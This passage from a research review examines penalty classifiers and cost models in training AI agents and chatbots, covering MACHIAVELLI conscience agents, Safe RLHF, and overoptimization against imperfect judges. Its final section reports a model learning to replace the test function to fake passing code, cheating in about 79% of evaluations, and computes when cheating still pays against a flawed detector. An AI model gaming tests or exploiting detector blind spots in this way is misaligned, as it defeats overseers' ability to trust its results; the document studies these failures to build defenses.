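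With GALAD, the agent's training never involves the moral model, so the agent has less opportunity to learn that model's weaknesses. But the generator can still propose harmful actions that Delphi judged acceptable, and the agent will prefer them if they earn points. Adding an oracle lowered GALAD's harm score from 1.26 to 0.45.

### Limits of the oracle

An oracle can be no more accurate than its labels. Ammanabrolu and colleagues showed crowdworkers 210 labeled situations, each with the preceding 15 turns of play, and collected five judgments of each. The workers agreed with the label on whether the action was good or bad 67% of the time, but matched the full label, including who was affected and how severely, only 24% of the time.

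The original annotators had agreed with each other far more often, on at least 95% of a sample of 42 scenarios. They applied shared rules to the source code and did not consider the events leading up to an action. For example, breaking into a house counts as bad whatever the reason. An agent that followed these labels perfectly would avoid some actions that readers of the story would accept, and take others they would object to.

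The oracle also looks only one action ahead. *Ethics in Action* (Li, Devidze and colleagues, 2024) criticizes earlier methods for giving each action a fixed moral score without considering the moral value of the situations that follow. For example, a player who refuses to lie to a guard may later have to fight one. In four of the 25 games, GALAD did more labeled harm with the oracle than without it, though chance may explain some of these cases, since two of the differences are very small. An oracle agent's results are therefore a useful reference point, but an agent that planned ahead could do less labeled harm.

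### The MACHIAVELLI agents

MACHIAVELLI extended the same approach to power-seeking. Swoboda and Lauwaert reviewed the original 2023 results in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024). The conscience agent did better than a similar agent without a conscience in ten of the thirteen categories of ethical violation, but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. Swoboda and Lauwaert suggest that the classifier's training data didn't clearly treat white lies and lies by omission as immoral, whereas MACHIAVELLI counts both as deception.

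Mujtaba and colleagues later retrained both kinds of agent on ten of the benchmark's test games. They chose games that covered many kinds of harm and left out two very long ones to save time. They trained each agent on a single game for 50,000 steps. The conscience gives every available action three scores, for immorality, harm to others' well-being and power-seeking. Each score that passes its threshold lowers the action's value by a fixed amount, as in Jiminy Cricket. The penalties were 1, 1 and 2, much smaller than the 10 in Jiminy Cricket, so a valuable action could more easily outweigh its penalty, although this depends on the scale of the action values.

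In the table, points are a percentage of those available, and random play defines 100 for the other measures.

| | Random play | No conscience | With conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 12.0 | 29.7 | 27.7 |
| Total labeled power | 100 | 164 | 106 |
| Harm to others' well-being | 100 | 177 | 106 |
| Ethical violations | 100 | 162 | 106 |

Training without a conscience raised labeled power 64 above its level in random play, and the conscience removed 90% of that increase. The agent with the conscience still made 89% of the point gain over random play that the agent without it made. Labeled deception fell from 142 to 98 and trespassing from 197 to 102, so two of the three weaknesses in the original results did not reappear.

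On average, then, the agent scored points with much less labeled power. If it had replaced each flagged action with another power-seeking one, the labels would have recorded the substitutes and the total would have stayed high. This is encouraging evidence for the method, at least at this amount of training.

Power scores varied widely between games, however. For the agent without a conscience, the standard deviation across the ten games was between 144 and 193 for the four kinds of power. The average for each kind is therefore uncertain by roughly 46 to 61 points, about as much as the conscience reduced it. A comparison within each game could be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one for the conscience agent. As in Jiminy Cricket, a few games may account for much of the reduction.

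Playthrough length could also matter, since labeled power adds up over scenes. Mujtaba and colleagues note that some agents get caught in loops that change how long a game lasts. They don't report average lengths, so it is unclear whether shorter playthroughs contributed to the reduction.

### Steering a finished agent

The main proposal in Mujtaba and colleagues' paper is to leave the trained agent alone and combine its choices with those of a classifier. It uses the power classifiers described earlier, which had high recall but a precision of only about 11% to 30%. For money, for example, a recall *R* of 0.891 and an F1 score of 0.453 give a precision of

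$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1} = \frac{0.453 \times 0.891}{1.782 - 0.453} \approx 30\%$$

Recall and precision measure the classifier as a yes-or-no test, but the steering method uses its scores to rank the actions on a menu. The lower an action scores compared with the others, the more likely the agent is to take it. False alarms on a menu of harmless actions may lose the agent points, but they don't directly add labeled power. Steering depends most on whether the classifier scores a power-seeking action higher than the other actions on the same menu.

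The combined policy is a weighted average of two sets of probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{agent}}(a) + \alpha\,P_{\text{classifier}}(a)$$

In this formula, *α* is the weight on the classifier, from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent's original policy gives a harmful action a probability of 90% and the classifier gives it 5%. The combined policy gives it 47.5% at *α* = 0.5 and 22% at *α* = 0.8. Whatever probability the classifier assigns, the action keeps at least 1 − *α* of its original probability, so this method is much weaker than a ban.

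Mujtaba and colleagues steered agents away from each kind of power and, in a separate test, toward it. They steered each agent on only one kind of power or type of violation, and the power figures below average the results for the four power agents. The points and fairness columns show results from steering away from the targeted behavior.

| Weight on classifier | Points | Total power, steering away | Total power, steering toward | Fairness violations |
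|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.7 | 164 | 164 | 172 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 103 | 109 | 116 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 99 | 111 | 106 |
| 0.5 | 15.6 | 96 | not reported | 100 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 95 | 113 | 112 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 90 | 113 | 103 |
| 1 | 11.9 | 88 | not reported | 90 |

Total power fell steadily as the weight on the classifier rose, but most of the fall came with the first small increase. At a weight of 0.2, even steering toward power reduced labeled power from 164 to 109. The direction of steering changed the result by only about 6 points, so most of this fall probably came from disrupting the agent's play.

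Earning points in these stories may require a long series of particular choices. If the classifier makes a fifth of the choices, the agent has about a 1% chance of making 20 in a row by itself. Once the agent leaves the route it has learned, its play becomes more like random play, which has a labeled power of 100. Mixing in random choices instead of the classifier's would have been a useful control.

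The classifiers did add information, particularly at higher weights. At a weight of 0.8, the social influence score was 70 when steering away from social influence and 129 when steering toward it. The original agent scored 167, higher than both, so a comparison with that agent alone exaggerates the classifier's contribution.

Training with a conscience gave a better trade-off between points and power than steering did. At a weight of 0.2, the steered agent had about the same labeled power as the conscience agent (103 compared with 106) but earned 19.2% of the available points instead of 27.7%. An agent trained with the penalty can learn which unflagged choices lead to points, whereas steering is applied after training, when the agent can no longer adjust its plans. The same learning could also lead an agent to harmful choices that the classifier misses, so training with the penalty carries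 a greater risk of overoptimization.

Fairness violations did not fall steadily. The fairness classifier was the weakest, with a recall of 67% and an F1 score of 0.026, which implies a precision of about 1%. Mujtaba and colleagues attribute the uneven results for fairness and killing to classifiers with few training examples. But the killing classifier had a recall of 94%, and labeled killing still rose from 90 to 101 when the weight increased from 0.4 to 0.5. The averages at a weight of 0.5 are uncertain by about 5 points for fairness and 7 for killing, so chance may explain part of this pattern.

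### The gap between the classifiers and the oracle

At a weight of 1, the agent chooses actions using only the classifier and ignores points. The oracle earned 13.1% of the available points and the classifier-only agents earned 11.9%. Both scores are close to random play, so random play is a fair baseline for comparing them. Each agent in the table avoids only the kind of power in its row.

| Power label | Classifier only | Oracle | Share of the oracle's reduction |
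|---|---|---|---|
| Well-being | 90 | 64 | 29% |
| Physical impact | 89 | 56 | 24% |
| Money | 92 | 39 | 14% |
| Social influence | 58 | 31 | 60% |

The last column compares how far each agent falls below 100. For money, the classifier-only agent fell by 8.5 and the oracle agent by 61.4. The total power scores, 88 for the classifier-only agents and 89 for the oracle agents, can obscure the gap because they include the three kinds of power that each agent made no attempt to avoid.

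The classifiers' test results did not predict how much of the possible reduction each classifier achieved. Recall was at least 85% for every label, but the share achieved ranged from 14% to 60%. Although the money classifier had the highest precision and nearly the highest recall, it came furthest from matching its oracle.

The gap between the classifier-only agent and the oracle may have several causes. The classifier-only agent samples its actions from the classifier's probabilities, so it sometimes takes one that scores badly. If the oracle always takes the action with the lowest label, this difference alone would produce a gap. The classifiers also learned to predict whether an action involves any power, while the final score depends on how much. Chance could matter for money, where the classifier-only agent's standard deviation across games was 30.

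Missing information may be another cause of the gap. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng et al., 2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with probabilities, on 44 sets of examples of AI misbehavior, four of them from MACHIAVELLI. In those four, Jev saw a scene and two options, but the labels also depended on annotated consequences of the chosen option, which were not in the text. An oracle has this information before it chooses. A better classifier might guess the consequences correctly more often, but it could not infer them all from the text, so any penalty that acts before the outcome is visible may be unable to close the whole gap.

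These agents can't show whether training would exploit the classifiers, because the classifier-only agent gets no task reward. It has no incentive to favor harmful actions that the classifier misses and the task would reward over other missed harms. The gap between this agent and the oracle measures the effect of ordinary classifier mistakes, and that effect could be larger if harmful actions earned reward.

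### Why these results do not show an overoptimization curve

MACHIAVELLI agents choose actions from prewritten menus. They can't reword a threat to make it look harmless, although they can choose a harmful action that happens to be worded harmlessly. In Jiminy Cricket, the agent can choose between different wordings that GPT-2 proposes, but for the conscience agents, GPT-2 was not trained to satisfy the classifier. Agents that write their own text have more freedom, and in *hacktrace (2026)* a coding model evaded a detector that relied on word patterns.

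An agent choosing from a menu of actions can still replace harm the classifier detects with harm it misses, because a long story may offer a high-reward route whose harmful steps go undetected. The results above suggest that this was not the main outcome in these games, but they don't show how often it happened or whether it was becoming more common.

Detecting overoptimization requires predicted and labeled scores from the same agent at several points in training. The MACHIAVELLI tables include labeled scores only for finished agents. If an agent's final labeled power is 106, its power may still have been falling when training stopped, or it may have reached 95 earlier and started rising again. Hendrycks and colleagues tracked immorality during training and found that it was lower with the conscience at every step. They didn't report the classifier's scores alongside it, so their results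 can't be used to tell whether predicted and actual immorality diverged.

Researchers could fill this gap with little extra work by saving the agents every 5,000 steps, letting each saved version play its game, and recording both the classifier's scores and the annotations. Testing several penalty weights would show whether a stronger penalty delays a turning point or prevents one.

### A later study that tracked both scores

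Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) made this kind of measurement for chatbots in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 7 billion parameters, using Jev to judge whether responses were harmful. For harmful prompts, the reward was 1 minus Jev's estimated probability of harm. For other prompts, the reward discouraged refusals. In each of 300 steps, the model wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts.

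Two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss-120b, scored responses throughout training without affecting the reward. The researchers used these scores to count confident misses, which were responses that a reference model classified as harmful but Jev passed with at least 93% confidence. They compared the first 50 steps with the second half of training.

In the main Llama run, confident misses fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful prompts, as measured with Qwen3Guard. They fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. But the harm that Jev detected usually fell faster, so confident misses made up a growing share of the remaining harm. This resembles the earlier illustration with noisy estimates, where predicted harm falls more than true harm but true harm does not start to rise.

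The result changed when the reward used a threshold, giving 1 to responses with a harm probability below 0.5 and 0 to all others. In both Llama runs, confident misses rose significantly, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. The attack success rate on a separate benchmark of harmful requests still fell from 28.7% to about 16%, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the increase in confident misses.

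This seems to contradict Jiminy Cricket, where a threshold worked better than raw scores. The difference may come from how each agent uses the score. The chatbot learns by comparing its eight responses to the same prompt. With the thresholded reward, all eight received the same value 92% of the time, and using the probability lowered this to 70–75%. In Jiminy Cricket, a flagged command loses action value immediately, so the agent can learn without gradual differences in the penalty.

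The choice of classifier also mattered. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, confident misses showed no clear change when judged by Qwen3Guard, but rose in both runs when judged by gpt-oss-120b. The rise was significant in one run, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal but then provided the requested content.

The reference models were unreliable. Two people labeled 200 responses from late in two Llama training runs. Of the responses that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged as unsafe or controversial, only 13% were harmful by the final human label (95% confidence interval 5% to 23%). The two labelers often disagreed with each other. Even the stronger judges GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of the ten confidently passed responses that were harmful by the final human label.

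The absolute rates of missed harm are therefore probably far too high. The direction of change may still be right if the reference models made the same kinds of mistakes throughout training, but the human labels cover only the last 50 steps, which isn't enough to confirm this. The study also differs from the games because a text-game agent can earn points through the harm itself. In the study, the reward for harmful prompts came entirely from the judge, so a harmful answer earned nothing extra for being useful.

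## Toxicity classifiers and safety cost models in language models

Unlike the training in the study by Lee and colleagues, most chatbot training rewards usefulness, and a detailed answer to a dangerous question can be more useful than a refusal. Such training can push the policy toward harmful answers that the penalty model fails to detect. Earlier researchers used harm classifiers to filter or steer language models' text rather than as training penalties.

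### Filtering and steering

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tried to make a 1.4-billion-parameter language model less toxic. They defined toxicity as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that would probably make someone leave a discussion. They measured it with Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments.

The researchers tested three methods, alone and together. The first removed documents with high toxicity scores from the training data, and the strictest version kept only 22% of all documents. The second drew up to four continuations of each prompt and kept the first that another classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third used a small classifier to steer the model's internal activations toward less toxic text during generation. The table gives the share of prompts for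 which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 for toxicity.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts | No prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 44% | 16% |
| Steering | 76% | 25% | 5% |
| Strictest data filter | 41% | 17% | 4% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% | 1% |
| Both filters | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Both filters and steering | 8% | 1% | 0% |

The best earlier result, from a different model, was 49% for toxic prompts and 17% for non-toxic ones, so the combined methods lowered the automatic score 6-fold and 17-fold, respectively.

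At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per model. Average human ratings fell too, largely in step with the classifier's scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. But after strong filtering, most of the continuations that the classifier still scored as likely toxic were false alarms, according to the raters. With the strictest data filter, 30% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

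A filter can produce this pattern just by removing toxic text at a higher rate than harmless text. Suppose a classifier flags 100 continuations, of which 80 are toxic and 20 are harmless. If filtering removes 90% of the toxic ones but only half of the harmless ones, 8 toxic and 10 harmless continuations remain. Lowering the score further would then mostly remove harmless text.

The data filter also made the model worse at predicting text. Predictions worsened more for text about female actors than male actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than in White-aligned English. Among ethnic groups, they worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

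The classifier's scores for the remaining toxicity were also misleading. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the filtered model with tweets, the automatic toxicity measure was 22% for African-American English and 14% for White-aligned English, but human raters found similarly low toxicity for both.

The errors in this study tended to be false alarms, whereas the main worry about a training penalty is missed harm. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately showed raters more of the high-scoring continuations. The methods also applied little optimization pressure toward the classifiers' blind spots. No task reward favored toxic text, and choosing among four samples moves the output by a KL divergence of at most 0.64, compared with about 10 in Gao and colleagues' largest best-of-*n* tests. These results are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning with a penalty, but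 they show how false alarms can mainly affect particular groups.

### How Safe RLHF works

Dai and colleagues developed Safe RLHF, which trains the policy directly against a learned harm score. They started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot that gave harmful answers to about half of their test prompts.

Crowdworkers judged helpfulness and harm separately. They labeled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. They then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, for example, workers may prefer a detailed answer for helpfulness and a refusal for harmlessness. Workers agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

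The reward model learned from the helpfulness comparisons alone. The cost model learned from both the harm comparisons and the safety labels. For a pair in which response *h* is more harmful than response *l*, its training loss is

$$L = -\ln\sigma(C_h - C_l) - \ln\sigma(s_h C_h) - \ln\sigma(s_l C_l)$$

Here *C* is the cost score, *s* is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe, and *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>). The first term rewards the network for scoring the more harmful response higher. The other two reward it for scoring harmful responses above zero and safe ones below.

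Suppose a harmful response scores 2 and a safe one scores −1. The three loss terms are 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, which total 0.49. Doubling both scores lowers the total to 0.15, although the ranking and both classifications were already correct. The loss keeps falling as the scores spread out, so the cost has no natural maximum or minimum. In their second and third rounds, Dai and colleagues added a small penalty on the square of the score, which discourages extreme values but doesn't rule them out.

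The policy then trained on the reward minus *λ* times the cost, where *λ* is an adjustable multiplier. Dividing the result by 1 + *λ* keeps the updates at a similar size as *λ* changes. With *λ* = 1, reward and cost have equal weight, and with *λ* = 4, cost has 80% of the weight. Training also included a KL penalty, measured from the model at the start of the round.

Dai and colleagues repeated the process three times. In each round they gathered responses from the latest model, had crowdworkers judge them, and trained new reward and cost models. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the chatbot to find prompts that still drew harmful answers, and added those prompts to the training data.

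### Results over three rounds

The share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human ratings of the final model rose by 238 Elo points for harmlessness and 364 for helpfulness, which correspond to winning about 80% and 89% of comparisons with the original model. GPT-4's ratings of the model rose by 268 points for harmlessness and 245 for helpfulness.

The cost scores moved in the same direction. Alpaca-7B's responses had scores split almost evenly around zero. The first round of training shifted the scores lower, and the second reduced the number above zero. In the third round, most stayed below zero while helpfulness scores rose. A learned penalty therefore produced a large reduction in harm that people could confirm, with no sign of a reversal by the end of the third round.

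This is encouraging, but each round used a new cost model trained on fresh responses, so the result doesn't show what happens when one cost model is optimized for a long time. Retraining each round is the approach implied by Gao and colleagues' formula for staged training. It makes overoptimization less likely, so a developer who kept the first cost model throughout might see a different result.

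The comparisons between responses also seem to have helped. When Dai and colleagues replaced the cost model with the raw output of a safety classifier, harmlessness improved much less. Fixed penalty weights also did worse than the adjustable multiplier. Weights of 0.5 or less favored helpfulness over safety, weights of 5 or more did the opposite, and weights of 1 and 2 were better but still fell short of Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues describe the extreme cases as over-optimizing one objective. This differs from overoptimization in Gao and colleagues' sense, because a policy can neglect helpfulness even if both learned scores are perfectly accurate.

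### The penalty most like a reward model

An unbounded cost score learned partly from comparisons resembles a reward model more than the other penalties described so far do. If the scaling laws apply to any penalty, they should apply to this one.

With a fixed *λ*, the setup closely matches optimization against a reward model, because the policy maximizes a single learned score, *R* − *λC*, where *R* is the reward score. The curves for reward models should then describe true helpfulness minus *λ* times true harm, but not necessarily harm alone. For example, the combined quality could peak because helpfulness begins to decline while harm is still falling.

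The limit on average cost changes the problem. Once the policy reaches it, the multiplier tends to hold predicted harm near the limit while training keeps raising the reward. The earlier illustration with noisy estimates suggests what could go wrong. With its invented numbers, a penalty weight of 0.3 keeps predicted harm exactly at its starting level. True harm then rises by

$$\Delta C = m_n\,\frac{0.6 - 0.3}{\sqrt{0.82}} \approx 0.33\,m_n$$

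where *m*<sub>*n*</sub> is the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. This is an increase of 0.59 when the agent picks the best of 16 plans and 1.07 when it picks the best of 1,000. A developer watching the average cost would see a flat line in both cases. A stricter limit, such as the −3 in the later rounds of Safe RLHF, leaves some room for this kind of drift, but nothing in the method reveals how much room is enough.

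### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Even with an accurate cost model, a limit on average cost also has the weakness that safe responses can offset unsafe ones. For example, if one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5, the average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second response is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*.

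A model can meet a limit on average cost while many of its responses exceed that limit, because costs vary widely between responses. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a model under a limit of 0 using a method related to DPO, and preferred a version with an average cost of −0.58 and a standard deviation of 16.70. If the costs were roughly normally distributed, about 49% of responses would have been above zero. On the same assumption, about 13% would have been above zero for the first-round Safe RLHF model, which had an average cost of −11.64 and a standard deviation of 10.14. That model was safer by this measure but had a much lower average reward, 0.39 compared with 4.26.

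Peng and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training Alpaca-7B on prompts for which its average cost already met the limit, though nearly half of its responses scored as unsafe. Safe RLHF did little to reduce that share because the model already satisfied the constraint. Near the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe.

Their remedy is to ignore negative costs. The policy maximizes

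$$R(x,y) - \lambda\,\max\{C(x,y),\,0\}$$

for prompt *x* and response *y*, apart from the usual KL penalty. A very safe response now contributes zero, so it can't make up for an unsafe one. In practice, the algorithm sorts each batch by cost score. It trains on reward alone for the responses that score as safe, and on both reward and cost for the rest. The multiplier can only rise, up to a maximum that the developer sets.

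The next table compares this rectified penalty with Safe RLHF and SACPO, which learns directly from comparisons, as DPO does. It shows the share of responses that each judge rated unsafe. Safe RLHF and the rectified penalty both trained against the cost model in the third column. GPT-4o judged responses to 100 of the test prompts.

| Starting model | Method | Unsafe by cost model | Unsafe by GPT-4o |
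|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 56% | 52% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 9% | 19% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 19% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | Rectified penalty | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 58% | 63% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 23% | 27% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 46% | 65% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Rectified penalty | 9% | 14% |

The rate of unsafe responses, as classified by GPT-4o, was 13 percentage points lower with the rectified penalty than with Safe RLHF for both starting models. Other differences in training may explain some of this gap. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca was a public model that Dai and colleagues had trained with their own settings. Peng and colleagues trained both versions of Llama, but the policy's learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was 2.5 times higher with the rectified penalty.

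The change should also prevent a policy from offsetting real harm with a few extremely negative costs, a risk that Kwa and colleagues raise for unbounded scores. However, harmful responses that the cost model scores below zero still receive their full reward, and the penalty no longer favors a response at −10 over one at −0.1. The method therefore depends more on the cost model's zero point correctly separating safe responses from harmful ones.

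Results were weaker on unfamiliar kinds of harm. One set of 100 prompts tested common sense about physical safety, for example by asking for a reason to hold soda in your mouth for an hour to remove plaque. GPT-4o judged 16% of the original models' responses safe, compared with 49% after training with the rectified penalty. The cost model had learned from different prompts and may not have scored this type of bad advice as harmful.

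Later methods replace the condition on average cost with other conditions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that requires high statistical confidence that the policy meets its limit, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. The second addresses rare but severe failures, which an average can hide.

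### Cost models that flag safe answers

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that cost models like the one in Safe RLHF penalize too many safe answers. In one example, a response refused to help someone steal government data and called the plan dangerous and unethical. The Safe RLHF cost model gave this refusal a score of 0.70, which counted as unsafe. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues suspect that the model's score depends on alarming words instead of the meaning of the response.

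They also explain this mathematically. When two safe responses are compared, the ranking term in the loss pushes up the riskier one's score, perhaps above zero, which marks it as unsafe. Five responses form ten pairs, so their calculation weighs ten ranking terms against five safety labels. If the safer response scores −0.9, the riskier one ends up at about 0.1.

But the loss that Dai and colleagues describe includes both safety labels in every comparison, so the label terms multiply as fast as the ranking terms. For the riskier response, with score *C*<sub>2</sub>, the best score given *C*<sub>1</sub> = −0.9 then satisfies

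$$\sigma(C_2) = \sigma(C_1 - C_2), \qquad C_2 = \frac{C_1}{2} = -0.45$$

This is still on the safe side, no matter how often the pair appears. The loss doesn't force the mistake, but a trained network could make it for other reasons, such as relying on keywords.

It is unclear how often Safe RLHF cost models flag safe responses as unsafe. On 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data, Pandit and colleagues found that the cost model flagged all 534 unsafe responses but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Its accuracy was 58%, while Dai and colleagues reported between 85% and 96% for their three cost models. A different threshold or scaling of the scores could produce this gap. Peng and colleagues also found that a Safe RLHF cost model rated 91% of the Safe RLHF chatbot's responses as safe, compared with 9% in one test by Pandit and colleagues that used different prompts.

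Their remedy combines a new cost model with a fixed penalty weight that applies only while the average cost is above the limit. The cost model learns only from safe and unsafe labels and gives a score between 0 and 1. Its 2,500 training examples include many harmless responses with alarming words. When they trained it on the Safe RLHF data instead, it flagged 22 of the 466 safe responses and missed 8 of the 534 unsafe ones.

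Pandit and colleagues tested each part separately, and people judged the responses of the resulting chatbots.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed weight above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Fixed weight above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Together, the two changes raised the share of safe responses by about 30 percentage points, much more than the 18-point sum of their separate gains. This strongly supports combining them on these prompts. However, the prompts came from the researchers' own collection, which also supplied the new cost model's training data, so the advantage may be smaller on other prompts.

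The fixed weight still needs tuning. With weights between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, remained unsafe. At 30, every response scored as safe, but many had low helpfulness scores. Pandit and colleagues prove that a large enough weight keeps the average cost close to the limit, but the guarantee applies to the cost model's score, not to actual harm. The method also still limits only the average cost, so under a limit of 0.5, half of the responses could have a cost of 1 if the other half had a cost of 0.

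The cost model's false alarms had little visible effect on how often the chatbot refused harmless requests. XSTest, a benchmark for this problem, includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Human judges found that the Safe RLHF chatbot responded properly to 221 of them and the new chatbot to 225. One possible reason for the small effect is that the policy learns from differences between scores. If the cost model overrates the harm of all responses by the same amount, training still favors the same responses, although the higher average keeps the multiplier high.

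### Judges outside the training loop

If a policy exploits its cost model, a separate judge should classify more responses as unsafe than the cost model does. At first sight, this happened in experiments by Peng and colleagues. After Safe RLHF training of Alpaca-7B, GPT-4o classified 19% of responses as unsafe and the cost model only 9%, whereas the two had roughly agreed about the original model.

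SACPO is a useful check because it is trained on comparisons rather than on this cost model's scores. The gap between the two judges' figures was just as large for SACPO, at 31% and 19% for Alpaca and 65% and 46% for Llama. Their figures seem to differ for trained chatbots in general, so the gap after Safe RLHF is poor evidence of exploitation. GPT-4o's figure of 19% is also uncertain by about 8 percentage points in either direction because it comes from only 100 prompts.

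The human reviews by Pandit and colleagues allow a more direct comparison. The team applied its new cost model to 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF chatbot, which had not been trained against that cost model, and 1,000 from its own chatbot, which had. Missed harm here means responses that the cost model classified as safe but human experts judged unsafe.

| Chatbot | Flagged by the new cost model | Missed harm |
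|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 21.4% | 7.2% |
| Trained against the new cost model | 10.2% | 5.6% |

Missed harm was about a fifth less common in the second row, and flagged responses were about half as common. If training had mainly taught the chatbot to exploit blind spots, missed harm should have been more common. Lee and colleagues also found that missed harm fell more slowly than detected harm when they trained with a harm probability. However, the rows describe two different chatbots rather than two stages of one training run, so missed harm could have been even lower at an earlier stage.

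Chittepu and colleagues got a less reassuring result with best-of-*n* sampling. They sampled several responses from a fixed model, subtracted a weighted cost from each reward score and kept the highest-scoring response. They measured harm with a separate cost model and with GPT-4o-mini. According to this cost model, a penalty weight of 0.6 made the selected responses much less harmful than no penalty did, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely changed, even at a weight of 2.

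They attribute this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as nearly the same thing. Its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scores from the separate reward and cost models. A judge that conflates the two qualities could easily miss one improving while the other gets worse.

This explanation is plausible, but GPT-4o-mini did rate responses as more harmless when the researchers raised the weight in methods that steer the model word by word, so it could detect the effect of a penalty. The cost model that selected the responses and the one that evaluated them were also trained on similar annotations, so they may share errors. If they do, some of the measured improvement would come from responses whose harm both models underestimate, and measuring how much would require human ratings of the selected responses.

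## Penalties based on imperfect cheating detectors

Whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is often a matter of judgment, so it is hard to tell whether a penalty reduced harm or only lowered the classifier's scores. Cheating on programming problems is easier to check, because researchers can run the correct tests on every answer. In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) used such problems to compare penalties based on detectors of different accuracy.

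Qwen3-4B, a small language model, was trained on 992 programming problems. A correct answer earned 3 points, and using the right format earned another 0.5. A loophole in the environment let the model substitute its own version of the function that runs the tests. An answer counted as cheating if it passed the model's own tests but failed the real ones.

Before training, the model cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of its answers. The prompt named the test function but did not mention the loophole, which the model found within about 100 training steps. Without intervention, the trained models cheated in about 79% of evaluations. In another 14%, they replaced the test function even though their solutions were correct.

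The penalty took 3 points from each flagged answer, as much as a correct answer earned. Wong, Engels and Nanda tried it with several detectors, running training three times for each. The first detector used the real tests and made no mistakes. For two others, they randomly flipped some of the first detector's verdicts to lower its accuracy to 90% or 70%. Another was a probe, a small classifier they trained to read the model's activations (the internal values it computes while processing text). The last was a language-model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5.

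| Detector | Accuracy during training | Average cheating after training | Runs with over 20% cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 100% | about 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Random errors | 90% | 15% | 1 of 3 |
| Random errors | 70% | under 20% | 0 of 3 |
| Probe | 80% | 0% | 0 of 3 |
| Judge | about 50% | under 20% | 0 of 3 |

The probe did better than a more accurate detector with random errors, but three runs are too few to establish a difference. A detector that failed in a third of all runs would still succeed three times in a row 30% of the time.

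The detector's accuracy had a clearer effect on coding. Across the 15 penalty runs, accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the share of test problems solved. Models penalized by the perfect detector solved more problems than models trained without the loophole, a result the researchers could not fully explain. The judge reduced coding performance significantly more than the probe or the perfect detector did. It caught 85–95% of cheating answers, so its low accuracy came mostly from false alarms. Because the penalty applies to a whole answer, a false alarm can discourage good code.

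*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (2026), the conference version, adds a medical chatbot that earns partial reward for agreeing with the user. It concludes that the best interventions preserve performance without a significant increase in cheating, but that imperfect detectors and variation between runs remain challenges.

### When cheating still pays

The run that failed with the 90% detector has a simple explanation. A cheating answer earned 3.5 points if the detector missed it and 0.5 if the detector caught it, which gives an average of

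$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

An unflagged wrong answer earned only 0.5, so on problems that the model could not solve, cheating was still worthwhile.

This calculation can also include false alarms. Let *p* be the chance that an honest attempt is correct, *w* the penalty, and *J* the detector's recall minus its false alarm rate, as before. Cheating then earns more on average than an honest attempt if

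$$3(1-p) > wJ$$

With random errors, a detector that is 90% accurate has a *J* of 0.8. At a penalty of 3, cheating then has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt on any problem that the model solves less than 20% of the time. The model's average success rate on the training problems was about 20% at the start, so its rate on many of them was probably below 20%. A penalty above 3.75 would remove cheating's advantage on every problem, and *Steering RL Training* suggests 4. With the 70% detector, the penalty would have to exceed 7.5.

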